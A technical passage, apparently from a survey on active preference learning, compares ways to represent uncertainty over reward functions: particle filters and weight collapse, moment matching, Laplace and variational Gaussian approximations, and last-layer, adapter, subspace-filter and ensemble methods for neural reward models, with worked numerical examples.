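Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that representing a target distribution with samples from another distribution takes roughly $e^{D}$ samples, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target from the sampled distribution. Information gain is the expected value of this divergence when the target is the belief after an answer and the samples come from the belief before it. Each bit of information therefore roughly doubles the number of samples needed, so 1,000 samples from the prior are enough for only about ten bits. Active learning reaches that limit quickly because it chooses the questions with the highest expected information gain.

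The effective sample size gives a stricter requirement. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) shows that it is approximately $N/\rho$ for $N$ particles, where $\rho$ is the average squared importance weight divided by the square of the average weight. In the middle column, $\rho$ is 1.64 after one answer and 141 after ten, whereas Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula gives 40 for ten answers. They differ because squaring emphasises a few very large weights, while the divergence averages their logarithms. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that $\rho$ is always at least as large as $e^D$, and can be infinite when $e^D$ is finite. Both numbers are the particle counts at which the estimates start to work, so a useful filter needs many times more particles.

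The number of dimensions matters because learning more weights takes more information. If the answers halve the plausible range of each weight, one-eighth of the prior remains with three weights, but only about a millionth remains with 20. Of a thousand samples drawn from the prior, about 125 would remain with three weights and almost certainly none with 20.

Researchers first studied this collapse in weather forecasting. Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, simulated one update with 10, 50 and 100 unknowns, using 316, 17,676 and 100,000 particles respectively. Each unknown had its own measurement, with noise as large as the prior uncertainty. The largest importance weight still moved towards one as the number of unknowns grew, despite the extra particles. The information formula gives an average of half a bit per measurement, so 100 measurements provide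 50 bits and would require about 10^15 particles.

*Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017) explains why a single particle can end up with most of the importance weight. The particles' log-likelihoods are roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation that grows as $\sqrt{d}$. Among 1,000 draws, the two highest are typically about 0.27 standard deviations apart. The best particle therefore has about twice the weight of the second best when the standard deviation is 3, and about 3,000 times the weight when it is 30.

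Bickel, Li and Bengtsson (2008) show in *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions* that collapse depends on an effective dimension, not simply on the number of weights. The effective dimension adds up the prior variance relative to the noise in the directions that the data measure. Ten comparisons measure at most ten directions, even with 4,096 weights, and provide at most ten bits of information. Collapse is therefore slower for comparisons than for weather data, where one update can include thousands of measurements. It becomes severe when a system asks enough questions to learn many weights well.

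### Remedies and their costs

The most direct repair is to move the particles after resampling by running a few Metropolis–Hastings steps from each. Identical copies then separate, and each stays distributed according to the posterior. But each step requires computing the likelihood of every past answer, which the filter was meant to avoid. With eight weights and 100 past answers, moving 1,000 particles five times each takes 4 million multiplications, 500 times as many as one reweighting. The moves can run in parallel, and the system needs them only when the effective number of particles is low.

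*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) uses a fix that needs less computation. It represents the possible users as particles, fits a Gaussian to them after each answer, and draws new particles from it. This produces new reward functions without reprocessing old answers. However, if the particles form two groups, the Gaussian will put many of the new ones in the gap between them.

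*Tempering* introduces an answer gradually, by first raising its likelihood to a power below one. With 1,000 particles and likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1, using the square roots of the likelihoods leaves an effective number of 800. After resampling and moving the particles, the second half of the update leaves about 890, compared with 610 for a single full update. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) presents tempering as the alternative to using more particles when the prior and posterior are far apart. Tempering is rarely worth the trouble for one noisy comparison, but it is more useful when answers arrive in batches, since ten at once could reduce the effective number from 1,000 to 7. Bickel and colleagues suspect that very high-dimensional problems would need too many stages.

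A new Markov chain avoids the collapse because it doesn't depend on old samples being in the right place. A sensible compromise is to reweight after each answer and run a new chain only when the effective number falls below half. In the middle column, this would skip every other chain. It would skip more later in a session, when answers usually provide less information.

### When samples are a good choice

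For a handful of reward weights and a few dozen answers, few methods do better than sampling. It is simple to program, needs no assumption about the shape of the belief, and becomes more accurate with more computation. Bıyık and colleagues made it the built-in belief model in their software library, and assumed linear rewards to keep it manageable. Bayesian REX showed that Markov chains remain practical for dozens of weights. A filter that never moves its particles works on a much smaller range of problems. Burnat's 2,048 particles can absorb about 11 bits of information, which 21 answers at 0.53 bits each would provide. The main experiments averaged 36 questions per run, but later questions are less informative, so the particles may have been enough. The near-zero losses on the easier test problems don't show whether they were, because a version that asked no questions did almost as well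 there.

Storing 1,000 samples of a billion-parameter reward model would take 8 terabytes, and each sample would need a full pass over the data at every step.

Samples are also useful when the belief has several peaks. Suppose half of all tenants want a quiet street and half want nightlife, so the weight on noise is close to −1 or +1. The average weight is zero, which describes a tenant who doesn't care about noise, and hardly any tenants are like that. A set of 1,000 particles would have about 500 near each value. One answer with likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1 under the two values would shift the balance from 50–50 to 90–10 without creating any particles in between.

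A Markov chain handles this case less well. If the density between the peaks is lower by a factor of $e^{10}$, a walk with small steps will hardly ever cross from one to the other. Starting several chains in different places can find both peaks, but the number of chains that end up at each peak doesn't show how probable it is. Particles drawn from the prior keep the right proportions, as long as enough of them survive near each peak.

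The peaks appear only if the model allows for different kinds of people, for example through a prior with several types, like the one Chajewska and Koller fitted to their clinic data. *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* includes in each particle a guess at each person's group. Pooling everybody's answers under one linear reward function would not reveal the groups, because the posterior would be log-concave, and so have only one peak, whatever the answers were. If half the tenants chose the quiet flat and half the lively one, that peak would sit near zero, and more answers would only narrow it.

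## Replacing the belief with a Gaussian after each answer

With linear rewards and Bradley–Terry answers, the belief has a single peak, so a Gaussian often describes it reasonably well. A Gaussian belief consists of a mean for each weight and a covariance matrix. With 20 weights, that is 230 numbers (20 means and 210 distinct covariances), however many answers have been given. A set of 1,000 samples takes 20,000 numbers, and a particle filter that moves its particles also has to revisit every past answer.

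Each answer turns the Gaussian belief into a distribution that is not Gaussian, so the system has to pick a new Gaussian to replace it. It can match the mean and covariance of the exact posterior, fit a Gaussian at the posterior's peak, or search for the Gaussian closest to the posterior by some measure.

### Moment matching

Moment matching replaces the exact posterior after one answer with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. The system uses this Gaussian as the prior for the next answer. This procedure is called assumed density filtering, which *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (2023) describes as an exact update followed by moment matching.

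Guo and Sanner took the method from Herbrich, Minka and Graepel's *TrueSkill*, which describes a system for rating video game players on Xbox Live. The system models each player's skill as a Gaussian and adds up the performances of a team's members. The result of a game shows which team's total was higher. Guo and Sanner treat an item as a team and its attribute values as the players. Any attribute value that two items share cancels out and does not affect the update.

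The earlier example of two independent weights with standard normal priors shows how this works. The person says, without any chance of error, that $w_1$ is larger than $w_2$. Let $\Delta = w_1 - w_2$ and $S = w_1 + w_2$. Before the answer, both have mean 0 and variance 2, and they are independent. The answer shows that $\Delta$ is positive and provides no information about $S$. The positive half of a Gaussian with variance 2 has mean $2/\sqrt{\pi} = 1.13$ and variance $2 - 4/\pi = 0.73$. Since $w_1 = (S + \Delta)/2$ and $w_2 = (S - \Delta)/2$,

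$$\mathbb{E}[w_1] = \frac{1.13}{2} = 0.56, \qquad \mathbb{E}[w_2] = -0.56$$

$$\text{Var}(w_1) = \text{Var}(w_2) = \frac{2 + 0.73}{4} = 0.68, \qquad \text{Cov}(w_1, w_2) = \frac{2 - 0.73}{4} = 0.32$$

The correlation is 0.32/0.68, or 0.47. It is positive because the answer implies that $w_1$ exceeds $w_2$, so if $w_2$ is high, $w_1$ must be even higher.

The same reasoning works for any number of weights. Let $m$ and $\Sigma$ be the current mean and covariance, $\psi$ the features of the chosen outcome minus those of the rejected one, and $s^2$ the variance of the Gaussian noise in the person's judgement. The update is

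$$m' = m + \frac{\Sigma\psi}{c}\,h(t), \qquad \Sigma' = \Sigma - \frac{\Sigma\psi\psi^\top\Sigma}{c^2}\,h(t)\,[h(t) + t]$$

where $c^2 = \psi^\top\Sigma\psi + s^2$, $t = \psi \cdot m / c$, and $h(t)$ is the standard normal density at $t$ divided by the cumulative probability up to $t$. A high $t$ means that the system expected the answer. At $t = 2$, $h$ is 0.055, and at $t = -2$ it is 2.37, so a surprising answer moves the means 43 times as far as an expected one.

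These formulas assume probit answers. The Bradley–Terry model has no such closed form, but the answer still depends on the weights only through the single number $w \cdot \psi$. Sauré and Vielma prove in *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* that matching the full mean and covariance therefore requires only one-dimensional integrals, however many weights there are. They designed their method for market research, where consumers choose between products. Their program updated the belief almost instantly.

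*Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* obtains a Gaussian by simulation instead. It samples reward differences consistent with the answer, updates the belief for each as if the person had stated it, and averages the resulting densities. The paper calls this average Gaussian, but an average of Gaussian densities with different means is a mixture, so treating it as a single Gaussian is another approximation. The belief stayed small even though the test problems had about $2^{99}$ feasible outcomes.

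### What a diagonal covariance forgets

Guo and Sanner's belief has no covariances, so in the two-weight example it would lose the correlation of 0.47.

Suppose $w_1$ is the value of a balcony and $w_2$ the value of a garage. The person has said that a balcony is worth more than a garage, and now says that a garage is better than no garage, so $w_2 > 0$. Both answers are free of error. The table shows the resulting belief.

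| Covariance | Earlier answer | Mean of $w_1$ | Mean of $w_2$ | Probability that $w_1 > w_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact posterior) | Either | 1.13 | 0.47 | 100% |
| Full | Balcony over garage | 1.06 | 0.49 | 77% |
| Full | Garage over no garage | 1.09 | 0.40 | 89% |
| Diagonal | Balcony over garage | 0.56 | 0.49 | 53% |
| Diagonal | Garage over no garage | 1.09 | 0.40 | 79% |

If the covariance is diagonal and the balcony question comes first, the second answer raises the garage's value from −0.56 to 0.49 but leaves the balcony's at 0.56. The system then gives only a 53% probability that the person values the balcony more than the garage, even though they have said so with certainty, and it may waste a question by asking again. A full covariance raises both values but still loses some information, because a Gaussian has no sharp boundary at $w_1 = w_2$.

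Losing this information also makes the result depend on the order of the answers. *Expectation Propagation* (2014) calls this order dependence the weakness of assumed density filtering. In the table, reversing the order almost doubles the balcony's value with a diagonal covariance but changes it by 3% with a full one.

Minka (2013), in *Expectation Propagation for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, addresses this problem by going back over the answers. Each update multiplies the belief by a Gaussian factor that approximates one answer's likelihood, and expectation propagation stores these factors. To revisit an answer, it divides that answer's factor out of the belief, updates on the answer again using a belief that reflects all the others, and stores the new factor. Minka reports that four or five passes are typically enough and that the result is significantly more accurate than a single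 pass. However, memory grows with the number of answers, and the passes sometimes fail to converge.

A diagonal covariance can still work well enough in practice. In Guo and Sanner's simulations, their recommended method reduced the average loss with every question, even though the simulated users answered according to a different model from the one used in the updates. They also tried users whose weights were correlated and noticed little difference. But they did not compare their belief with a full-covariance one, so the effect of leaving out the covariances is unknown. TrueSkill, which also uses separate Gaussians, predicted real *Halo 2* games slightly better than the Elo chess rating system did in three of the four game types.

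A diagonal covariance matrix is easiest to justify when the full matrix is too large. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) recommends keeping one variance per player, or a single variance shared by all players, when there are many of them. The full matrix for 20 reward weights is small, so there is no good reason to drop the covariances.

### Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation centres the Gaussian on the most probable weights and sets its spread from the curvature of the log-density there. If each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$, and $\beta = 1$, the negative log-posterior is, up to a constant,

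$$L(w) = \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-w \cdot \psi_i}\right)$$

This function is convex, so standard optimisation finds its minimum $\hat{w}$. Its matrix of second derivatives at that point, the Hessian, is

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i p_i(1 - p_i)\,\psi_i\psi_i^\top, \qquad p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\hat{w} \cdot \psi_i}}$$

The belief is then a Gaussian with mean $\hat{w}$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives the same covariance for linear preferences.

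Each answer adds curvature in the direction $\psi_i$, in proportion to $p_i(1-p_i)$. This factor is 0.25 for a toss-up, about 0.1 for an answer predicted with 88% probability, and about 0.01 at 99%. For the same difference in features, a toss-up therefore adds about 25 times as much curvature as a pair with a 99% prediction. Small changes to the weights alter the prediction much more near a toss-up than near 99%, so the answer to a toss-up is more useful for distinguishing between similar sets of weights.

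The outcomes must also differ for an answer to add curvature. Two identical flats are equally likely to be chosen, but their feature difference is zero, so the answer adds no curvature. Comparing a cheap flat in the suburbs with an expensive one in the centre would add a lot if the model's predicted ratings for them were about equal.

The Laplace approximation needs a smooth likelihood. If the person never makes a mistake, the posterior in the balcony and garage example is the prior cut off along the line $w_1 = w_2$. It still peaks at zero, and its curvature on the permitted side is the same as the prior's, so the approximation would return the prior unchanged.

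### Updating the covariance without inverting it again

Inverting a $d \times d$ matrix takes about $d^3$ operations. However, one answer adds a matrix of rank one, meaning that it changes the curvature in only one direction, and the Sherman–Morrison formula updates the inverse directly:

$$\Sigma' = \Sigma - \frac{a\,\Sigma\psi\psi^\top\Sigma}{1 + a\,\psi^\top\Sigma\psi}, \qquad a = p(1 - p)$$

The rank-one update takes about $d^2$ operations. With 4,096 weights and a billion operations per second, it takes about 0.02 seconds, while a fresh inversion takes over a minute. The covariance formula for moment matching has the same form and also takes about $d^2$ operations. Zhou and Biyik use a Kalman filter to make similar updates in part of a neural network.

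The shortcut is not exact for the Laplace approximation, because a new answer moves $\hat{w}$, which changes $p_i$ for every earlier answer and therefore every term in the Hessian. With 100,000 comparisons and 4,096 weights, recomputing the sum takes 1.7 trillion operations, or about 28 minutes. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* gives this full pass over a growing dataset as one reason for applying the Laplace approximation to only the last layer of a network.

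Some methods avoid the problem by dropping the curvature factors:

$$V = \lambda I + \sum_i \psi_i\psi_i^\top$$

This matrix depends only on which pairs the person has compared, so rank-one updates are exact. But an answer the model predicted with high confidence counts as much as one it gave even odds. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, measure the possible error with $\kappa$, the largest value of $1/[p(1-p)]$. It is at least 4, and about 150 if rewards can differ by five points. A guarantee based on $V$ has to allow for this worst case. For a fixed dataset, Li and colleagues use the curvature factors to tighten an earlier guarantee by a factor of at least $\sqrt{\kappa}$, or about 12 in this example, ignoring constants and logarithms.

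As a compromise, they also describe calculating each answer's curvature when it arrives and never revising it. Their online method processes each answer once and then discards it, so its memory use does not grow with the number of answers. The fixed curvatures become slightly outdated as the estimate moves, which matters most for early answers, when the estimate is furthest from its final value.

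### Variational inference

Variational inference treats the choice of Gaussian as an optimisation problem. It searches for the distribution $q$ with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to the posterior, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$. The system can't calculate this divergence without the normalising constant, but minimising it is equivalent to maximising

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}_q[\log P(y_i \mid w)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{prior})$$

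The sum favours weights that explain the answers, and the other term keeps $q$ close to the prior. With linear rewards and a Gaussian $q$, each expectation is again a one-dimensional integral over $w \cdot \psi_i$.

*Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski, 2026) applies this approximation to Gaussian processes, combining an expert's comparisons with direct measurements. The method keeps a Gaussian over the values at $M$ reference points, and fitting it to $n$ observations takes on the order of $nM^2 + M^3$ operations. With 100 reference points and 1,000 comparisons, that is about 11 million operations per pass. A full Gaussian process over the 2,000 outcomes in those comparisons would take about 8 billion.

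Variational inference tends to give $q$ too little spread. The divergence becomes very large if $q$ puts probability where the posterior has almost none, but increases only a little if $q$ leaves out part of the posterior. The best $q$ therefore tends to stay inside the posterior. A diagonal covariance makes this worse. If the posterior is Gaussian and two weights each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the best diagonal $q$ gives each a variance of only 0.19. Moment matching with a diagonal covariance would keep the variance at 1. It minimises the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, which is large when $q$ misses places where the posterior has probability.

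Wang and colleagues use variational inference to learn how a person weighs several criteria. They use a Dirichlet distribution over the weights instead of a Gaussian because the weights must be positive and sum to one, which a Dirichlet guarantees. Refitting the belief takes under a second. This speed matters because their method for choosing questions simulates many possible sequences of answers and refits the belief for each.

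Wang and colleagues tested the variational belief on eight real datasets with simulated decision-makers, who made 20 to 80 comparisons and gave biased answers up to 30% of the time. They compared it with a method that treated every answer as a hard constraint. The score measured how strongly each method supported the correct order of each pair, with 1 as the maximum. With no biased answers, the hard constraints scored higher on seven of the eight datasets, for example 0.959 against 0.936 on the first. With 30% biased answers, the variational belief scored higher on all eight, with 0.856 against 0.799 on the first. They did not compare the belief with long Markov chains, so the experiment does not show whether its spread was right.

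The program estimates the slope of the objective from random samples, and these estimates can be very noisy. Wang and colleagues reduced the noise by drawing standard Gaussian numbers and transforming them into weights with a smooth function, so the program could compute how each sample changes with the parameters of $q$. On the first dataset, this cut the median variance of the slope estimates from 7.35 to 0.02.

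### Which approximation to choose

To see how the methods differ, suppose there is only one weight, the value of a balcony, with a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. In each of five pairs, the two flats are identical except that one has a balcony, and the person chooses that one every time. The system uses the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta = 1$.

| Method | Mean | Standard deviation |
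|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 3.43 | 1.76 |
| Moment matching, one answer at a time | 3.45 | 1.47 |
| Laplace | 2.74 | 1.59 |
| Variational Gaussian | 3.41 | 1.59 |

The exact posterior is skewed to the right. Choosing the balcony five times out of five makes negative values very unlikely, but it fits a value of 8 slightly better than a value of 4, so only the prior limits the upper tail. The Laplace approximation puts the mean too low because it centers the Gaussian on the posterior's peak, which lies below the mean. Moment matching gets the mean almost right, but it discards the upper tail after every answer. Each update is accurate on its own, but after five the standard deviation is 17% too small. The variational approximation also gets the mean almost right, and its standard deviation is 10% too small.

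All three beliefs are overconfident here, which could make a system stop asking questions too early. The problem usually shrinks as answers accumulate, because the posterior becomes more Gaussian. Minka found that Gaussian approximations improved substantially with more data for this reason.

| Method | Depends on answer order? | Must keep old answers? | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment matching, one pass | Yes | No | Loses tails and sharp boundaries, and errors accumulate |
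| Laplace, refitted each time | No | Yes | Centres on the peak instead of the mean |
| Laplace, frozen curvature | Yes | No | Early curvatures become outdated |
| Variational, refitted each time | No | Yes | Too little spread |

With a few dozen weights and a few hundred answers, keeping the answers takes almost no memory and refitting to all of them takes a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to accept errors that build up from one answer to the next. The Laplace approximation is the easiest to program. Variational inference with a full covariance is better when the system needs accurate average rewards, for instance to decide what to recommend. Sampling is also practical at this size and usually more accurate, so a Gaussian is mainly worthwhile when the system must make many trial updates before each question.

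One-pass methods are more useful when there are thousands of weights or a constant stream of answers. Storing 100,000 comparisons of 4,096 features takes 3.3 GB, whereas the covariance matrix takes 134 MB. In these cases, moment matching with a full covariance is a sensible default. It is also the only one of the three methods that can handle error-free answers. The Laplace approximation ignores them in the example above, and the variational objective is infinitely bad for every Gaussian, because every Gaussian puts some probability on weights the answer has ruled out.

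None of these methods suits a belief with several peaks. For the tenants split between quiet streets and nightlife, moment matching would centre the Gaussian between the two groups, and the Laplace approximation would cover only one of them. In one of Minka's tests, the posterior had three peaks, and expectation propagation, the Laplace approximation and variational inference all captured only one.

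A mixture can represent such a belief, with a separate distribution for each type of preference and a probability for each type. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* does this for people who put cost, safety or sustainability first depending on the situation. Its variational updates take time roughly proportional to the number of types times the number of answers. But they treat each type's weights as independent of everything else in the model, so they are prone to the same overconfidence as a diagonal covariance.

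## Beliefs over neural network reward models

The Gaussian approximations work well when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For images and text, nobody can supply those features in advance. A clip of ten 84-by-84-pixel colour frames contains 211,680 numbers. If a robot arm moves slightly, thousands of them change, but the person's opinion of the clip may stay the same. No weighted sum of pixels can express "the cup stayed upright", so the system has to learn the features as well as their weights.

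Neural networks can do this, but they need many parameters. The small network described earlier has 5,377, and reward models for chatbots, which start from a language model, usually have billions. A full covariance matrix is infeasible for models that large, so most methods model uncertainty in only one part of the network and treat the rest as known.

| Where the uncertainty is kept | Example | What the program stores |
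|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 5,377 parameters | 29 million covariances |
| Last layer | 512 weights | 262,144 covariances |
| Small adapters | Gradients shortened to 8,192 numbers | A matrix with 67 million entries |
| Low-dimensional subspace | 200 directions | 40,000 covariances |
| Separate heads | 100 small networks on a shared model | Under 5% more parameters |

None of these is always best, according to *RewardUQ*, which compared several of them.

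### The last layer

Last-layer methods keep a belief over only the weights that turn an embedding into a reward, and fix the rest of the network, often called the backbone. Bayesian REX sampled those weights with a Markov chain. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin instead use a Laplace approximation in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, and call their method Bayesian RLHF. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard process of training a reward model on comparisons and then training a chatbot or robot to score well on it.

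Size is one reason to stop at the last layer. Another is that the Hessian of a whole network may not give a valid covariance matrix. The loss can still curve downwards in some directions where training stops, and inverting the Hessian would then produce negative variances. Freezing the backbone avoids this problem because the posterior over the last layer is log-concave.

The last layer in Bayesian RLHF has about 512 weights, and their covariance matrix $H^{-1}$ takes up 2 MB. If $\delta$ is the difference between the embeddings of two answers, the variance of their reward difference is $\delta^\top H^{-1}\delta$. The method uses this uncertainty to choose which answers to compare. It scores the candidates with a posterior sample, takes the highest-scoring one, and picks a rival according to a setting $\alpha$. At 0 it picks the answer whose chance of losing is most uncertain, at 1 it favours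 strong answers, and in between it mixes the two criteria.

Cercola and colleagues first tested Bayesian RLHF on the Rosenbrock function, a standard optimisation problem with a narrow, curved valley. The task was to find the lowest point using only comparisons between pairs of points. In two dimensions, Bayesian RLHF's final error was 44% lower on average than that of a Gaussian process, which completed only about 850 queries in the ten hours allowed. In ten dimensions, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 queries, while Bayesian RLHF finished all 4,000. However, 650 comparisons involve at most 1,300 points, whose covariance matrix needs 14 MB, and the computer had 13 GB of memory. The crash therefore probably had more to do with that implementation than with Gaussian processes in general.

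The second test trained a reward model based on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Another reward model, PairRM, stood in for the human judge. The table shows how often the trained model predicted the preferred answer in new comparisons, where guessing would score 50%.

| Training comparisons | Random pairs | Most uncertain rival ($\alpha = 0$) | Equal mix ($\alpha = 0.5$) | Strong rival ($\alpha = 1$) |
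|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (average of three runs) | 56.1% | 59.6% | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| 3,500 (one run) | 54.9% | 58.7% | 61.6% | 63.5% |

Choosing the pairs helped, but how much is uncertain. The larger experiment was a single run, and its baseline did worse than it had with 1,400 comparisons, which suggests a lot of noise. The largest gain also came from the setting that relies least on uncertainty, since with $\alpha = 1$ the belief affects the choice of pairs mainly through the random sample that picks the first answer.

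Training also changed the last two layers of the backbone, about 6 million parameters, so the belief covered only 512 of the trained parameters and treated the rest as exact. Whenever those layers change, the embeddings change, and the program has to recompute the covariance matrix from all the answers.

### Small adapters

Adapters extend the uncertainty to weights deeper in the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a large weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the two thin matrices at rank 16 have 131,072 entries in total, compared with 16.8 million in the original.

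Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, measure uncertainty through adapters while training a language model by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO has no separate reward model. Instead, the reward of an answer depends on how much more probable training has made it:

$$r(x, y) = c \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the current model, $\pi_0$ the original one, and $c$ a constant. The last term cancels when a person compares two answers to the same prompt.

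For each pair, the program computes the gradient $g$ of the reward difference with respect to the adapter weights. It then scores the pair by $\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g}$, where $V$ is the sum of $gg^\top$ over the pairs already chosen. With a linear reward, $g$ is the feature difference $\psi$, so $V$ is the matrix of compared pairs from the previous section without the prior term. A pair gets a high score if its reward difference depends on combinations of weights that earlier questions have not tested.

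Lin and colleagues say the adapter gradient is 1–2% of the size of the full model, which is 70 to 140 million numbers for a 7-billion-parameter model. They multiply it by a random matrix that shortens it to 8,192 numbers and roughly preserves the inner products between gradients. At that length, the matrix $V$ takes up 537 MB. Shorter gradients gave worse results in their tests, and longer ones gave no improvement.

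The experiments used three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on summaries of Reddit posts and long answers to questions. In each round, the program generated 3,000 pairs and requested labels for 50 of them. The trained models' answers generally earned higher rewards than those of models trained with random selection or two rival methods, although in one test all the methods performed about equally. The labels came from a reward model trained on human feedback, and the same model scored the final answers. The results therefore show that the method efficiently learned the reward model's preferences, including any errors in them.

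The supporting theorem applies to very wide, fully connected networks. Lin and colleagues argue that it extends to transformers, the type of network behind language models.

### Filtering in a subspace

The last layer and adapters are fixed parts of the network. Zhou and Biyik instead keep uncertainty along a few directions in the space of all the parameters, where moving along one direction can change every parameter at once. Their method, PreferenceEKF, works as follows:

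1. Train the network on a few labelled comparisons, eight in the main experiments, for 420 steps. Discard the first 20 versions of the parameters and keep every second one after that, which leaves 200 snapshots.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the snapshots vary most. These become the columns of a projection matrix $A$, which has 5,377 rows and 200 columns for the small network.
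3. Describe each candidate network by 200 numbers $z$, so that its parameters are $\theta = \theta_* + Az$, where $\theta_*$ is the last snapshot. The initial belief about $z$ is a Gaussian with mean zero and a variance of 0.07 in every direction.
4. Draw 100 samples of $z$, convert each into a full network, and ask about the pair with the highest information gain.
5. Update the Gaussian with an extended Kalman filter and return to step 4.

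A Kalman filter estimates a hidden quantity, such as an aircraft's position, from noisy measurements. Here the hidden quantity is $z$, and each answer is a measurement $y$, which is 1 if the person prefers A and 0 if they prefer B. The standard filter needs measurements that depend linearly on the hidden quantity. The extended Kalman filter allows a curved relationship by approximating it with its tangent at the current mean of $z$.

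Let $p$ be the predicted probability of A at the current mean $\mu$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the reward difference with respect to $z$. With $\beta = 1$, the slope of the probability is $h = p(1-p)\,g$, and the update is

$$S = h^\top \Sigma h + v, \qquad K = \frac{\Sigma h}{S}, \qquad \mu' = \mu + K(y - p), \qquad \Sigma' = \Sigma - S K K^\top$$

where $v$ is the variance of the measurement noise, which Zhou and Biyik set to 0.07. The filter also adds 0.0001 to every variance before each update, so the belief can always keep changing.

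These formulas use only the latest answer. Converting 100 samples into full networks takes about 108 million multiplications, which a modern computer can do in well under a second.

The tangent introduces an error that matters when an answer is surprising. Suppose there is only one direction, and the reward difference changes by four points per unit of $z$. The table shows the predicted probability of A at the mean, before and after one answer, with both variances at 0.07.

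| Before | Answer | Exact Bayesian update | Kalman update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | A | 61% | 73% |
| 99% | B | 97% | 98.8% |

After the toss-up, the Kalman update moves the reward difference about twice as far as it should. After the surprise, the update is only about a seventh as large as it should be. The logistic curve is almost flat at 99%, so along its tangent no reasonable change in $z$ could explain the answer, and the filter treats the answer as noise. Zhou and Biyik note that confident predictions lead to small updates. Small updates limit the damage from a careless answer, but they also make a confident mistake slow to correct. Zhou and Biyik recompute the tangent five times for each answer, which would change the figures in the table very little.

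### How PreferenceEKF performed

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and mazes. After the eight initial comparisons, each method selected 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs. The answers were simulated from the true rewards, and 5–15% of the answers were wrong.

PreferenceEKF was about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks and over 40 times as fast as Markov chains on the last layer. With actively chosen questions, it took 12 minutes, compared with 355 for a Laplace approximation of the whole network and 780 for the Markov chains. The other methods were slower mainly because they reprocessed all the answers after each new one. When Zhou and Biyik cut the other methods' training to match, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace versions failed to learn the preferences, but the Markov chains still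 worked.

PreferenceEKF also predicted new answers better than the ensemble, dropout and Laplace methods, and about as well as the Markov chains. Its lead over the ensemble remained when every method used only five sampled networks. However, it was often ahead before the first of the 60 questions. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the other methods had overfitted the eight initial comparisons. Their main statistical test averages performance over the whole session, so its result partly reflects this head start.

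The evidence that PreferenceEKF chose useful questions is weaker. Active selection greatly improved the ensemble, but for PreferenceEKF the difference between active and random selection was small and not statistically significant ($p = 0.077$). The belief was thus useful mainly for learning from the answers.

With real answers from crowd workers, no method predicted preferences well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between the workers' preferences, which a Gaussian can't represent because it has only one peak. People may also make different kinds of mistakes from those in the simulation, and this test can't separate the two explanations. Better predictions of preferences did not clearly lead to better behaviour either. When Zhou and Biyik trained robots on the learned rewards, all the methods produced similar results.

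Choosing a subspace also means assuming which reward functions are possible. Two hundred snapshots span at most 200 directions, and in the main experiments they all came from training on the same eight comparisons. Random directions can be used instead. They need no initial data and, with a large enough subspace, matched or beat the directions from training.

For images, Zhou and Biyik report that the computation needed for an update grows with the cube of the observation's size. The formulas above don't imply this growth, because $S$ is a single number whatever the size of the image. The growth may come from how their program represents observations. They replaced the 211,680 pixel values in each clip with an embedding of 512 numbers and tracked uncertainty only in the layers after it. On three image tasks, this version performed about as well as an ensemble, but it needed 150 initial comparisons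 because it also had to adapt the image network.

Zhou and Biyik acknowledge that nobody knows whether the method works for the largest reward models. With 9 billion parameters and 200 directions, the projection matrix alone would take up 14 terabytes. A practical version would have to confine the subspace to a small part of the model, such as its adapters.

### Ensembles, dropout and random priors

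A program can estimate uncertainty without a covariance matrix by training an ensemble of reward models from different random starting points and measuring how much they disagree. If five models' estimates of the probability that a person will prefer A range from 20% to 90%, the question is probably worth asking. If all five estimates are 70%, the person's answer may still be hard to predict, but the ensemble provides no evidence that the system would learn much from it.

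Training five models with a billion parameters each takes about five times as much computation as training one. Dropout takes less computation because it uses a single network. It switches off a random selection of the network's units on each run, so repeated runs give different rewards, which the program treats as posterior samples.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out a basic problem with dropout. Copying every answer in the dataset 100 times leaves the average loss unchanged, so training produces the same network and the same spread of predictions. A Bayesian belief would become much narrower after 100 times as many independent answers. In Zhou and Biyik's experiments, dropout was the only method whose chosen questions did no better than random ones on average.

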